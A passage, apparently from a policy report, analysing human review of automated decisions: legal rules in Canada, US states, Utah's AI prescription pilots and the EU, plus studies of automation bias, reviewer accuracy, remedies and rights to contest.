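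Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, instead bases review on how serious and lasting a decision's effects are. A department completes a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. At levels I and II, where effects are likely to be reversible and brief, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, where effects are difficult or impossible to reverse, a person must make the final decision, whether it is an approval or a refusal. A federal version of the rent-support system would plausibly reach level III, because a family that has lost its home cannot easily get it back. Caseworkers would then have to decide all 1,000 claims.

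US state laws on health insurance require human review only for adverse results. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids insurers to let an AI tool deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or other qualified professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history. Software can still approve care by itself. California generally requires insurers to decide requests to approve treatment in advance within five business days, or within 72 hours if they are urgent.

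Since 1 January 2026, Nebraska has barred insurers from using an algorithm as the "sole basis" for denying care as medically unnecessary. As with "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR, an insurer can evade this wording by adding a doctor who always agrees with the algorithm. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect on 1 July 2026, is harder to evade because it requires a medical director to review each such denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Neither law sets a minimum time per file. If a regulator suspected that denials were being signed every 1.2 seconds, as reporters alleged at Cigna, it would have to infer from the speed that no independent judgement took place.

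### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot in Utah starts with human review before prescriptions are issued, then withdraws it in stages. In October 2026 Nolla Health announced that its AI system would issue initial acne prescriptions to adults in the state. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports that patients verify their identity, complete a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. Within 10 to 15 minutes they receive a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. The system can select only from preapproved treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). It offers creams and other topical treatments but no oral drugs, and it does not treat severe acne.

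The legal basis is a contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which relaxes specified state rules for twelve months and states that it is not an endorsement of the technology. Nolla must follow the safety protocol attached to the agreement, and all parties must consent in writing to any change to the protocol. Nolla also may not use its terms of service to exclude liability for harm that the system's outputs cause.

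However, a state cannot waive federal law. Law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the questions of whether the system is a medical device and whether it needed clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In July, the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene in an earlier Utah pilot.

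Published accounts of the three stages differ:

| Stage | Nolla's announcement, as quoted by ABC News | ASCO AI in Oncology |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it | One physician approves every prescription |
| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | A physician reviews cases afterwards, daily |
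| After that | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every escalation or side effect | A physician reviews a sample each week |

The company's description is probably the better guide, though the protocol in the agreement binds the company. In both versions, humans review decisions before they take effect for only the first 100 patients. In the third stage, no one reviews most patients' cases individually unless something goes wrong.

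To move to the next stage, Nolla needs written approval from the state, 95% agreement between the system and physicians, and no serious adverse events. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. Nolla says clinicians have already agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases.

An agreement rate is weak evidence for removing the physicians because it doesn't show who was right when they disagreed with the system. If they disagree in 5 of 100 cases, those five can include both errors they corrected and correct prescriptions they made wrong. Patients benefit from the review only if the corrections outnumber the new errors. If the physicians were right all five times, removing them would add five wrong prescriptions per hundred patients, but if they were right only twice, patients would do slightly better without them. To find out how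 often the physicians were right, the state could ask a third dermatologist to judge the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the system.

Agreement can also hide mistakes that the system and the physicians share. "Independently" in Nolla's announcement means that the two physicians do not consult each other, not that they decide before seeing the system's proposal. If they wrote their own prescriptions first, at least for some of the 100 patients, their agreement with the system would be much more informative. Those prescriptions would also show how often two physicians agree with each other, which is needed to judge whether 95% is high or low for acne.

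A group this small could meet the requirement of no serious adverse events by luck. If 3% of patients would suffer such an event, there is about a 5% chance that none of the first 100 would. Even 500 patients without one would rule out only rates above about 0.6%. Acne creams also commonly take two or three months to work, so a four-week stage can reveal severe irritation, but not that a treatment has failed or that a patient had a different disease.

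The short treatment list justifies the first step more than these tests do. For example, it excludes isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. If the worst likely result of a wrong prescription is sore skin and a month of ineffective treatment, a physician who finds the mistake a week later can still correct most of the harm. The list offers less protection if the system mistakes a skin cancer for a pimple, because every treatment on it would be wrong. The state should therefore use planted cases to test whether the system refers such patients to a doctor, since 100 ordinary patients may not include one.

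Moving from full review afterwards to a 10% sample needs a different kind of evidence. It is acceptable only if the earlier stages have shown that errors are rare and that patients notice and report the harmful ones. The state can learn from sampling that a system has deteriorated, but only slowly, and sampling does little for the individual patient. If the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and 5 are wrong, there is a 59% chance that the month's sample contains none of the 5. Over six months the chance of missing every wrong prescription falls to about 4%, but by then 30 patients have received one.

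Utah's other pilots set higher targets for a simpler task. In one, the company Legion renews some psychiatric prescriptions. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that clinicians must approve the first 250 requests and agree with the system in more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 after the decisions take effect, with a target of 99%. A renewal continues a treatment that a doctor has chosen, so reviewers have less to disagree about than with a first prescription. That may explain Nolla's lower target, but 95% allows five times as many disagreements as 99%.

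Another company, Doctronic, renews prescriptions for a wider range of drugs. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and about 10% of later ones go to a safety review. Counting by class is a sensible precaution, since 250 good decisions about blood pressure tablets are little evidence of good decisions about antidepressants. Nolla's first 100 patients are a small number to spread across the system's treatments.

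In an April 2026 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the Doctronic pilot, arguing that even a refill needs a physician's judgement. The next day, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was reviewing every refill in the first phase and that the system automatically escalated complex cases. That answers the objection only while the first phase lasts. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, made this point in May, warning that human review in such pilots "becomes episodic rather than continuous".

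The state could reply that it withdraws review only once it has evidence that patients don't need it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the early phases as a way to benchmark the AI against licensed providers. That is a fair reason to run a pilot in phases, provided that a bad result would stop it. Nolla's target of no serious adverse events is strict enough to stop the pilot, but physicians could meet its agreement target by approving whatever they see.

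### Reserving review for the decisions that need it

Prior review is expensive in proportion to the number of decisions, and AI makes decisions cheap. A platform that took ten million automated decisions a day, with four minutes of review for each, would need about 83,000 reviewers working eight-hour days. Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight is sometimes not humanly possible, and warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. Baum and Laux suggest that the speed and scale of AI agents may defeat review of individual outputs, while people can still set limits in advance. (For approval of agents' actions, see "How operators intervene, and when they cannot".)

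The usual response is to reserve prior review for decisions that are adverse or hard to reverse. If one in a thousand of the platform's 10 million decisions closed an account, 83 people could review all 10,000 closures. Comparing the harm from the two kinds of error also supports this approach, as do the laws in California and Canada.

Limiting human review to refusals works only if the rule is hard to get around. If an insurer needs a doctor's signature to refuse a request for ten physiotherapy sessions but not to approve two of them, its software can avoid review by approving two. California's law deals with this by covering decisions to delay or modify care as well as to deny it. A benefits agency would have to count a reduced award, or a claim left unanswered for three months, as a refusal.

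It can also be unclear which result is adverse. A bank that approves a loan gives the customer what they asked for, but may ruin them if they cannot repay it. Whether harm can be reversed also depends on the person. A two-week delay in rent support is an inconvenience to someone with savings but can mean eviction for someone without. An agency that cannot tell these claimants apart must either treat all of them as if the harm were permanent or accept that it will sometimes misjudge the harm.

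If caseworkers review only refusals, the agency doesn't learn about its mistaken grants and may conclude that the system makes none. Also reviewing 20 randomly chosen grants each week would take 80 minutes. After a year, the agency would have checked more than 1,000 grants, enough for a reasonable estimate of how many are wrong.

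## How well reviewers catch a system's errors

Whether review reduces errors depends on how many wrong outputs a reviewer corrects (*c*) and how many correct ones she wrongly changes (*f*). Researchers have measured one or both for doctors, recruiters, bankers and online workers, and the results vary widely. In one experiment, clinicians corrected about two-thirds of an AI system's mistakes and wrongly changed almost none of its correct answers. In another, inexperienced radiologists were right only a fifth of the time when the system's suggestion was wrong.

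### Too much trust and too little

According to a definition by Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, automation bias (accepting a machine's output without enough checking) produces two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a caseworker never looks for a second income because the rent-support system did not mention one. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong recommendation, as when the caseworker refuses the cleaner's claim on the system's recommendation, although the payslips in the file show a low income.

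Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to reject a system's advice even when it is good. It raises *f*, while automation bias lowers *c*. An agency's staff can show both, for example by trusting the system too much about income and too little about household size.

### Reviewing as signal detection

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study tasks such as finding a tumour on a scan or a weapon in a suitcase. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. The theory assumes that the caseworker feels some degree of suspicion about each file. Wrong proposals tend to look more suspicious than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. Her sensitivity is how well her suspicion separates wrong proposals from correct ones. Her threshold is how suspicious a file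 must look before she changes the result.

The usual measure of sensitivity is:

*d*′ = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 2% becomes −2.05. A caseworker who corrects 60% of wrong outputs and wrongly changes 2% of correct ones therefore has a sensitivity of about 2.3. A caseworker who changes wrong and correct outputs at the same rate has a sensitivity of zero, however many errors she catches.

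*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), which discusses the design of AI advice, points out that accuracy alone does not reveal a reviewer's threshold. Suppose the system gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong. One caseworker leaves 20 of those errors and adds 19 of her own, while a more cautious colleague leaves 35 and adds 4. Both finish with 39 errors, but a claim's outcome could still depend on which of them reviews it.

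The best threshold depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula. In simplified form, the evidence that an output is wrong must outweigh the evidence that it is correct by a ratio equal to the number of correct outputs for every wrong one, multiplied by the harm of changing a correct output and divided by the harm of missing a wrong one. For review to reduce harm, *c*/*f* must exceed this same ratio.

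The table applies this to a caseworker whose sensitivity stays at 2.3. The calculation assumes that the harms are equal and that suspicion follows bell curves of the same width for wrong and correct outputs.

| Outputs that are wrong | Evidence needed | Errors she should catch | Correct outputs she should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 4 to 1 | 71% | 4% |
| 1 in 20 | 19 to 1 | 45% | 0.8% |
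| 1 in 200 | 199 to 1 | 13% | 0.03% |

A conscientious caseworker who wants to minimise mistakes can be expected to miss most errors when they are rare, because nearly every suspicious file is then correct. If a wrongful refusal does ten times as much harm as a wrongful grant, she should intervene on much weaker suspicion, and would then catch about 44% of errors even when only 1 decision in 200 is wrong.

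People lower or raise their thresholds in this way without doing the calculation. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, participants missed 51.1% of those images. Taking a majority vote of seven people raised the miss rate further, because a vote reinforces whichever answer most people give. The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches avoids this problem because either person can block a match.

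The students were looking for cancer cells, not checking an AI system's answers, so the 51.1% does not predict how a caseworker would perform. But the experiment shows that people miss many rare targets even when told how many to expect.

### When the system's advice is wrong

Reviewers can also notice an error and fail to act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts assessed teaching videos alongside an AI system with errors planted in some of its ratings. The experts agreed with the planted errors much less than with correct ratings, and they detected 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Yet they revised their own ratings only slightly more often after seeing a planted error (21%) than after seeing a correct output (17%). This suggests that the experts' doubts about the system had little effect on when they revised their ratings. The figures do not show how many errors went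 uncorrected, because some experts' own ratings were already right and needed no revision.

Researchers at the University of Washington found a stronger effect in hiring. In their study, described in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and names and affiliations signalled each candidate's race. Participants first chose without help, then with simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. When the advice was biased, their choices came to reflect that bias.

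Medical experience reduces the effect of wrong AI suggestions on reviewers but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The supposed AI system was right about the first ten, which built up its credibility, and wrong about 12 of the next 40. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the system's suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

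Wrong advice may change where doctors look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) dropped from 71% to 39% when the AI system wrongly suggested there was no cancer. They looked at those cancers less often and for less time. Telling radiologists to think harder about the system's answer would not help those who never looked at the tumour.

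A study of knee scans also reports a figure of 45.5%, but it measures something different, and the study's overall result is much more encouraging. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) asked 40 clinicians to diagnose ligament tears from 200 MRI scans. Each clinician read the scans once with AI help and once without, in random order and at least two weeks apart. Accuracy rose from 87.2% without AI to 96.4% with it. Clinicians still made 290 mistakes in 8,000 assisted readings. In 132 of these, they followed a wrong AI diagnosis after getting the same scan right in their unassisted reading. Wang and colleagues attribute these 132 mistakes, 45.5% of the 290, to automation bias.

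That percentage is a poor measure of how well the clinicians reviewed. The AI system was wrong in 9.1% of readings. On those scans, the clinicians were right 77% of the time alone and 67% of the time with the misleading advice (*c* in the error formula). When the system was right, they departed from it about 0.7% of the time (*f*). The ratio of *c* to *f* was roughly 100, and a ratio of 10 would have been enough to improve on the system. Automation bias caused nearly half of the remaining mistakes because the clinicians and the system together had eliminated most of the others. The clinicians were unaware of the bias and denied in interviews that the system had misled them.

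Several conditions may explain why these clinicians did so much better than the radiologists. Wang and colleagues told them how accurate the system was at each level of confidence and showed them examples of its mistakes. The study also used a real system, whose mistakes may have been easier to spot than deliberately wrong suggestions, and the clinicians had no patients waiting.

### Recruiters and bankers who often ignored the advice

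The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers would stop discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and decided whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had already done a sums test or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

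About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received advice from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. The fair system removed that tendency, while the discriminatory system reversed it and also turned choices against Italians. Even when a system graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

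They also conclude that the professionals overrode the fair system to suit their own preferences. Their results support a weaker claim, that the advice shifted people's choices somewhat but left their existing preferences in place. Those preferences influenced choices about as much without AI as with either system. More important for an agency, frequent overrides do not prove that reviewers are filtering out discrimination, since these professionals often disagreed with the generic system and still passed on its bias.

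### Working under pressure

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested whether higher stakes make people more careful. They asked 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task at which people do barely better than chance. Participants gave a first answer, saw advice from an AI system that was wrong half the time, and could then change their answer. In the ordinary condition, they earned a 50-cent bonus for each correct answer. In a second condition, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer, and in a third, they had to answer within 30 seconds to earn the bonus.

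The threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first answer but did not consistently improve how they used the system's advice. The time limit lowered overall accuracy and led people to rely on the system, even though they used only about 20 of their 30 seconds on average. Some said they just followed its advice when they were timed. These were crowdworkers doing an unfamiliar and nearly impossible task, so trained caseworkers might do better. Still, an agency should not assume that penalties for mistakes will make up for a lack of time or skill.

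### Do people and AI do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people made decisions rather than created something. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when the person was more accurate than the AI system, and worse than the system alone when the system was more accurate. A plausible reason is that someone who knows more than the system can tell when to overrule it.

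The experiments in that analysis had been published by mid-2023, and later results are mixed. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment fit the pattern, since most would have done better by following the system. The knee study does not fit it, because clinicians and the AI system together reached 96.4% accuracy, compared with 90.9% for the system alone and 87.2% for the clinicians alone. People can evidently improve on a system that is more accurate than they are if they make different mistakes from it and can recognise which answer to trust. The 2024 average is therefore a poor basis for predicting how a particular arrangement will perform, but it is a reason to test the arrangement before relying on it.

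### Judges and unemployment claims

Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell whether the reviewer or the system was right. A judge who detains a defendant against a risk score's recommendation never finds out whether that person would have returned to court. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, 2023) estimated the missing outcomes by comparing judges who handled similar cases but released defendants at different rates. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant information that it lacked and reacted less to striking details.

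*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) reports a different result from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which compared cases in which the judge did or did not receive a risk assessment. The assessments did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate, but following them automatically would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge's own. The two studies cover different courts, tools and judges, so they can both be right. An average across judges would hide the 10% in the other study whose overrides help, and a court that knew who they were could learn from how they work.

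Michigan's unemployment agency offers a rare comparison between decisions made with and without staff. In October 2013 it introduced MiDAS, a rule-based system that looked for conflicts between claims and employers' records. The software sent claimants a questionnaire and could find them guilty of fraud if they did not answer in time. The penalty was four times the disputed benefit, plus interest.

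After legal challenges, the agency reviewed the fraud findings it had made up to August 2015. The results, published in 2017, showed that 85% of 40,195 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 findings with some staff involvement. An earlier stage of the review had found that 20,965 of 22,427 automated findings were wrong, which is the source of the often-quoted 93% figure.

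The drop in the error rate from 85% to 44% does not measure the effect of human review, because staff may have handled different kinds of cases and their involvement could be slight. But suppose staff had received the same mix of cases as the software and never dismissed a true case of fraud. Of every 100 findings, 85 would have started out wrong, and staff would have had to dismiss about 73 of them, or 86%, to bring the error rate among the remaining findings down to 44%. So even diligent reviewers could have left thousands of people wrongly accused, because the system was so unreliable. The agency needed to fix or stop the system, and involving staff in some cases did not make it do so.

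### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Cases like Michigan's support Green's (2022) argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Green examined 41 policies from around the world that require or recommend human oversight and found two flaws. First, people cannot reliably do what the policies ask, since they defer to wrong advice, override good advice and often cannot tell the two apart. Second, the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems, because a government can adopt a questionable algorithm, point to the person who checks it, and blame that person when something goes wrong.

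The argument's second step relies on the first, because citing reviewers in a system's defence would be reasonable if they caught most harmful errors. The evidence for the first step is more mixed than a general "cannot" implies. The results for radiologists reading mammograms and for most of the judges support Green, but those for clinicians reading knee scans do not.

One reply is that reviewers serve purposes other than accuracy, such as giving the cleaner a hearing. This reply works for governments that defend oversight on those grounds, but not for those that present reviewers as protection against mistakes, which is how Article 14 of the AI Act describes their purpose. Review also fails to give people a hearing when it is rushed, as when a caseworker signs 300 refusals in ten minutes.

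Another reply is that reviewers would succeed under better conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes that human operators have caught automated systems' errors in some settings. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) report in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* that the earlier paper sets four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct (not being exhausted, for example) and the intention to do the job properly. If reviewers fail because their employers neglect these conditions, Green's evidence counts against the employers, not oversight itself. But *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* also finds that measures such as training and confidence scores have inconsistent benefits. It also notes the irony that organisations often buy an AI system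 to avoid human mistakes and then ask the same humans to catch the system's mistakes.

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan. This is compatible with both replies. An agency that thinks better conditions would improve review could provide them, measure *c* and *f*, and publish the results. One that wants reviewers to give claimants a hearing could say so and make the system accurate enough without relying on reviewers to catch errors. The main difficulty is cost, since a small town council cannot easily pay for an experiment on every tool it buys. It could rely on tests by other councils with similar staff and workloads, as long as someone checks that they are in fact similar.

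### Which remedies work

Most proposed remedies for reviewers' bias remain untested. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a survey of existing reviews, found that those reviews mainly recommend measures against bias and seldom assess whether they work. Signal detection theory helps in judging the experiments that do exist, because a remedy can improve a reviewer's ability to tell errors from correct outputs (her sensitivity) or only change how readily she calls an output wrong (her threshold). If she only lowers her threshold, she catches more errors but also wrongly changes more correct outputs.

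Explanations hardly help reviewers catch an AI system's errors. In a study reported by Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, some doctors saw which part of an image had led to the system's diagnosis, while others saw a more general explanation of how it worked. When the system was right, the first group was right 92.8% of the time and the second 85.3%. When it was wrong, they were right only 23.6% and 26.1% of the time. Explanations that point to a specific part of an image seem to make advice more persuasive, whether or not it is correct. They could still raise overall accuracy if the system is usually right.

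An experiment with deliberately biased AI models had a similar result. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the biased advice lowered clinicians' accuracy by over 11 percentage points, and by about nine when it came with explanations. More evidence may help reviewers more than an explanation. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring experiment in which people did better when they saw candidates' ratings on several factors instead of a single overall score. The equivalent for the cleaner's caseworker would be seeing monthly payslips instead of the 41.

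Training and warnings have some effect. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that people adopted less of an AI system's bias when they were warned. In the University of Washington experiment, bias fell by 13% when participants began with a test of their own unconscious associations. But in the knee study, the system still misled clinicians 132 times after they had received a warning and seen examples of its errors. A general warning also tells a caseworker to be more suspicious, but not what to look for. Training on a specific weakness, such as how the system treats irregular hours, is more likely to raise her sensitivity.

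Planted errors can measure how well reviewers catch mistakes, and can keep reviewers alert. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose exercises that test whether people notice mistakes in AI advice, and argue that organisations should use them routinely. In a field experiment with 290 people on a platform where users label medical images for prizes, Epping and colleagues found evidence that test items change behaviour. The unlabelled images, a fifth of which showed cancerous cells, were mixed with images whose answers were known, and users received feedback on the known ones. When the share of cancerous cells among the known images rose from 20% to 50%, users missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms.

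The rent-support agency can estimate whether that exchange is worthwhile. Suppose 1 in 200 of the week's 300 proposed refusals is wrong, and the agency plants 15 more errors so that about 1 in 20 of the files a caseworker sees is wrong. If she adjusts her threshold as in the table, every two weeks she catches about one more real error and mistakenly grants about four more claims. The planted errors reduce harm only if a wrongful refusal is at least four or five times as bad as a wrongful grant. The agency must also remove every planted error before a letter goes out.

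Ten planted errors are too few to show that a caseworker who catches them all has a 100% catch rate. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the number planted, which gives an estimated rate of 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%.

**Asking for a probability** separates the reviewer's judgement from the choice of threshold. Some users in the field experiment stated how likely each cell was to be cancerous instead of answering yes or no. Epping and colleagues averaged nine people's answers and used the images with known answers to correct the average, which tended to be too low. The share of cancerous cells missed fell to around 9%, compared with 28% when nine people voted. False alarms rose, but only to about 3%. Nine readers per file is too many for a benefits agency's daily work, but the agency could ask each caseworker for a probability and set the threshold itself.

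**An independent first judgement** prevents the system's answer from shaping the reviewer's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that making people decide before seeing the AI system's advice, wait for it, or ask for it reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people liked these designs less. A first judgement does not guarantee that people will use the advice well. Haduong and Smith required one from every participant, and time pressure still led people to give up correct answers.

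**Lower caseloads** are necessary for careful checking but may not be enough. In workshops by Faas and colleagues, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or the system's known weaknesses. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on selecting job applicants, the quality of people's decisions depended on how thoroughly they verified the AI system's output. But Haduong and Smith's participants did not use all the time they had, so an agency that doubles the time per file should also check whether its staff open more documents.

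*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated using AI to save caseworkers time by directing them to likely payment errors in the main US food benefit. Reviewers either checked only the cases the AI flagged or did ordinary reviews as well. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met their payment error targets with flags alone and 25 with both kinds of review. The numbers were almost the same, 17 and 24, when reviewers corrected only 60% of the real errors flagged. Better software is therefore of little use if reviewers don't act on its warnings, and some ordinary review remains valuable for errors the software cannot detect.

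**Protection for reviewers who disagree** has the least direct evidence behind it but a strong rationale. If a manager questions a caseworker about every override and never about an approval, overriding becomes a personal risk, and she will want stronger grounds before doing it, even when claimants suffer as a result. In follow-up interviews by Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Reminding people of their responsibility made no difference in the hiring experiment that BrainFacts describes, so it is not a substitute for protection. An agency could instead audit equal numbers of approvals and overrides, and treat a missed error as seriously as a mistaken correction.

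Withholding the AI's advice is sometimes the best remedy. Wang and colleagues found a range of uncertain AI outputs for which clinicians did worse with the AI's help than without it. They estimated that hiding the AI's diagnosis in these cases would reduce automation bias by 41.7%, assuming that clinicians would then decide as they had when working alone. A later simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, found that withholding advice helps when people are more accurate than the system, but showing all of it is better when the system is more accurate.

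### Reviewing stronger systems

As AI systems improve, their errors become rarer, and this alone makes reviewers miss a larger share of them. The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise. If a caseworker's sensitivity fell from 2.3 to 1 while 1 in 200 outputs was wrong, and missing an error did as much harm as overriding a correct output, the best threshold for intervening would be so high that she should almost never intervene. Fluent text may add to the problem by making the system's answer seem more reliable than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but reports no study that tested it directly.

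*Confirmation bias* (2025) studied people judging answers from an AI system they knew was usually but not always right. None of the methods it tested gave an overall advantage, though showing arguments for both possible answers helped people when the system was wrong. In a second experiment, people who researched a question online became more confident in the system's answer even when it was incorrect. More time and access to information can thus mislead a reviewer who is looking for confirmation, although they help one who is looking for evidence against an answer.

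The same paper reanalysed earlier, more hopeful results and found that reviewers had probably succeeded because they had information the AI system lacked. That advantage shrinks as systems gain more information, and it will last longest where the relevant facts are not in any data the system receives. A caseworker may soon be unable to improve on the system's reading of a cleaner's payslips, but she can still phone the cleaner and learn that the busy month came from covering for a sick colleague.

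## Human review after a decision, and the right to contest it

The cleaner can also supply that fact herself after the refusal, if the agency gives her a way to. "Human review" after a decision can mean that the agency checks its own work, that it reconsiders a case on request, or that the affected person has a legal right to contest the result. An agency can run audits and answer complaints without owing any claimant a new decision.

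### Audits, requests and rights

When the institution starts the review, it chooses the files. The rent-support agency might draw 15 of each week's 300 refusals at random and have a senior caseworker decide them again, which comes to 780 claims in a year. If 5% of the refusals were wrong, the agency could estimate that rate to within about 1.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to judge the system. The cleaner gains much less, because her file has a 1 in 20 chance of being drawn. Even if it is drawn, she benefits only if the agency reopens the refusals it finds to be wrong. An auditor could report the 5% error rate and leave all 39 wrong refusals in place.

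The agency could instead pull every refusal in which one month's income was more than double the others. That search would find the cleaner's case, but only after somebody suspected the fault. Random sampling is slower but can find faults that nobody suspected.

A review that the affected person requests can draw on what she knows, which often includes something that is not in the file. But it does not help people who do not ask for one. If the agency offers such reviews only as a courtesy, it can decline, take six months, or run the same data through the same software and get the same result.

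Under a right to contest, the agency must reconsider the decision, and if it does not, the person affected can go to a regulator or a court. Article 14 of the Council of Europe's AI treaty moves toward such a right by requiring usable information and an effective complaint channel, but it does not set out the procedure.

### What the cleaner needs in order to contest

She first needs notice. In its letter, the agency has to tell her that it has refused the claim, that an AI system played a part, and where to send a challenge. If her online account only shows no payment, she may assume the claim is still pending and miss the appeal deadline.

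An applicant also needs reasons she can dispute. If she is told "We treated €2,400 as your usual monthly income", she can send twelve payslips that show otherwise. With only "Your eligibility score was too low" to go on, she might spend the whole appeal arguing about the size of her household.

The reviewer must then be able to grant the claim. If his job is only to check that the software applied the cut-off correctly, he will confirm that 41 is below 50 and close the case. He should not be the caseworker who approved the refusal, and he should read the payslips before the score, since automation bias can affect a second reviewer as much as the first.

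The person appealing needs enough time to collect documents from several employers, and the agency needs a deadline short enough for its answer to be useful. Without a deadline, the agency can defeat a good appeal by not deciding it. The agency should also keep the system's logs until any appeal is over.

Finally, if she wins, the agency should pay the support from the date of the original claim and correct the income record. If it pays only from the date of the appeal decision, she still owes the rent for the months in between. The system will probably refuse her again at the next renewal if the €2,400 stays in the record.

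### Four EU rules compared

No single EU provision gives the cleaner all of this. The table compares four provisions, including rules on deadlines and reasons from other articles of the same law.

| Provision | Decisions covered | Reasons | Reviewer | Time limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Solely automated decisions based on a contract or consent | On request, under Article 15 | A person at the organisation | One month to respond, extendable by two | Not specified |
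| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of most Annex III high-risk systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None | None | None |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | An online platform's decisions on content and accounts | A statement of reasons, under Article 17 | Qualified staff supervise, and automated means alone are not enough | Users have at least six months; platforms must be "timely" | Reversal if the complaint is justified |
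| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Decisions about platform workers that an automated system takes or supports | Explanation, with written reasons for serious decisions | The platform, with a trained contact person | Two weeks to reply | Correction or compensation, and steps to prevent a repeat |

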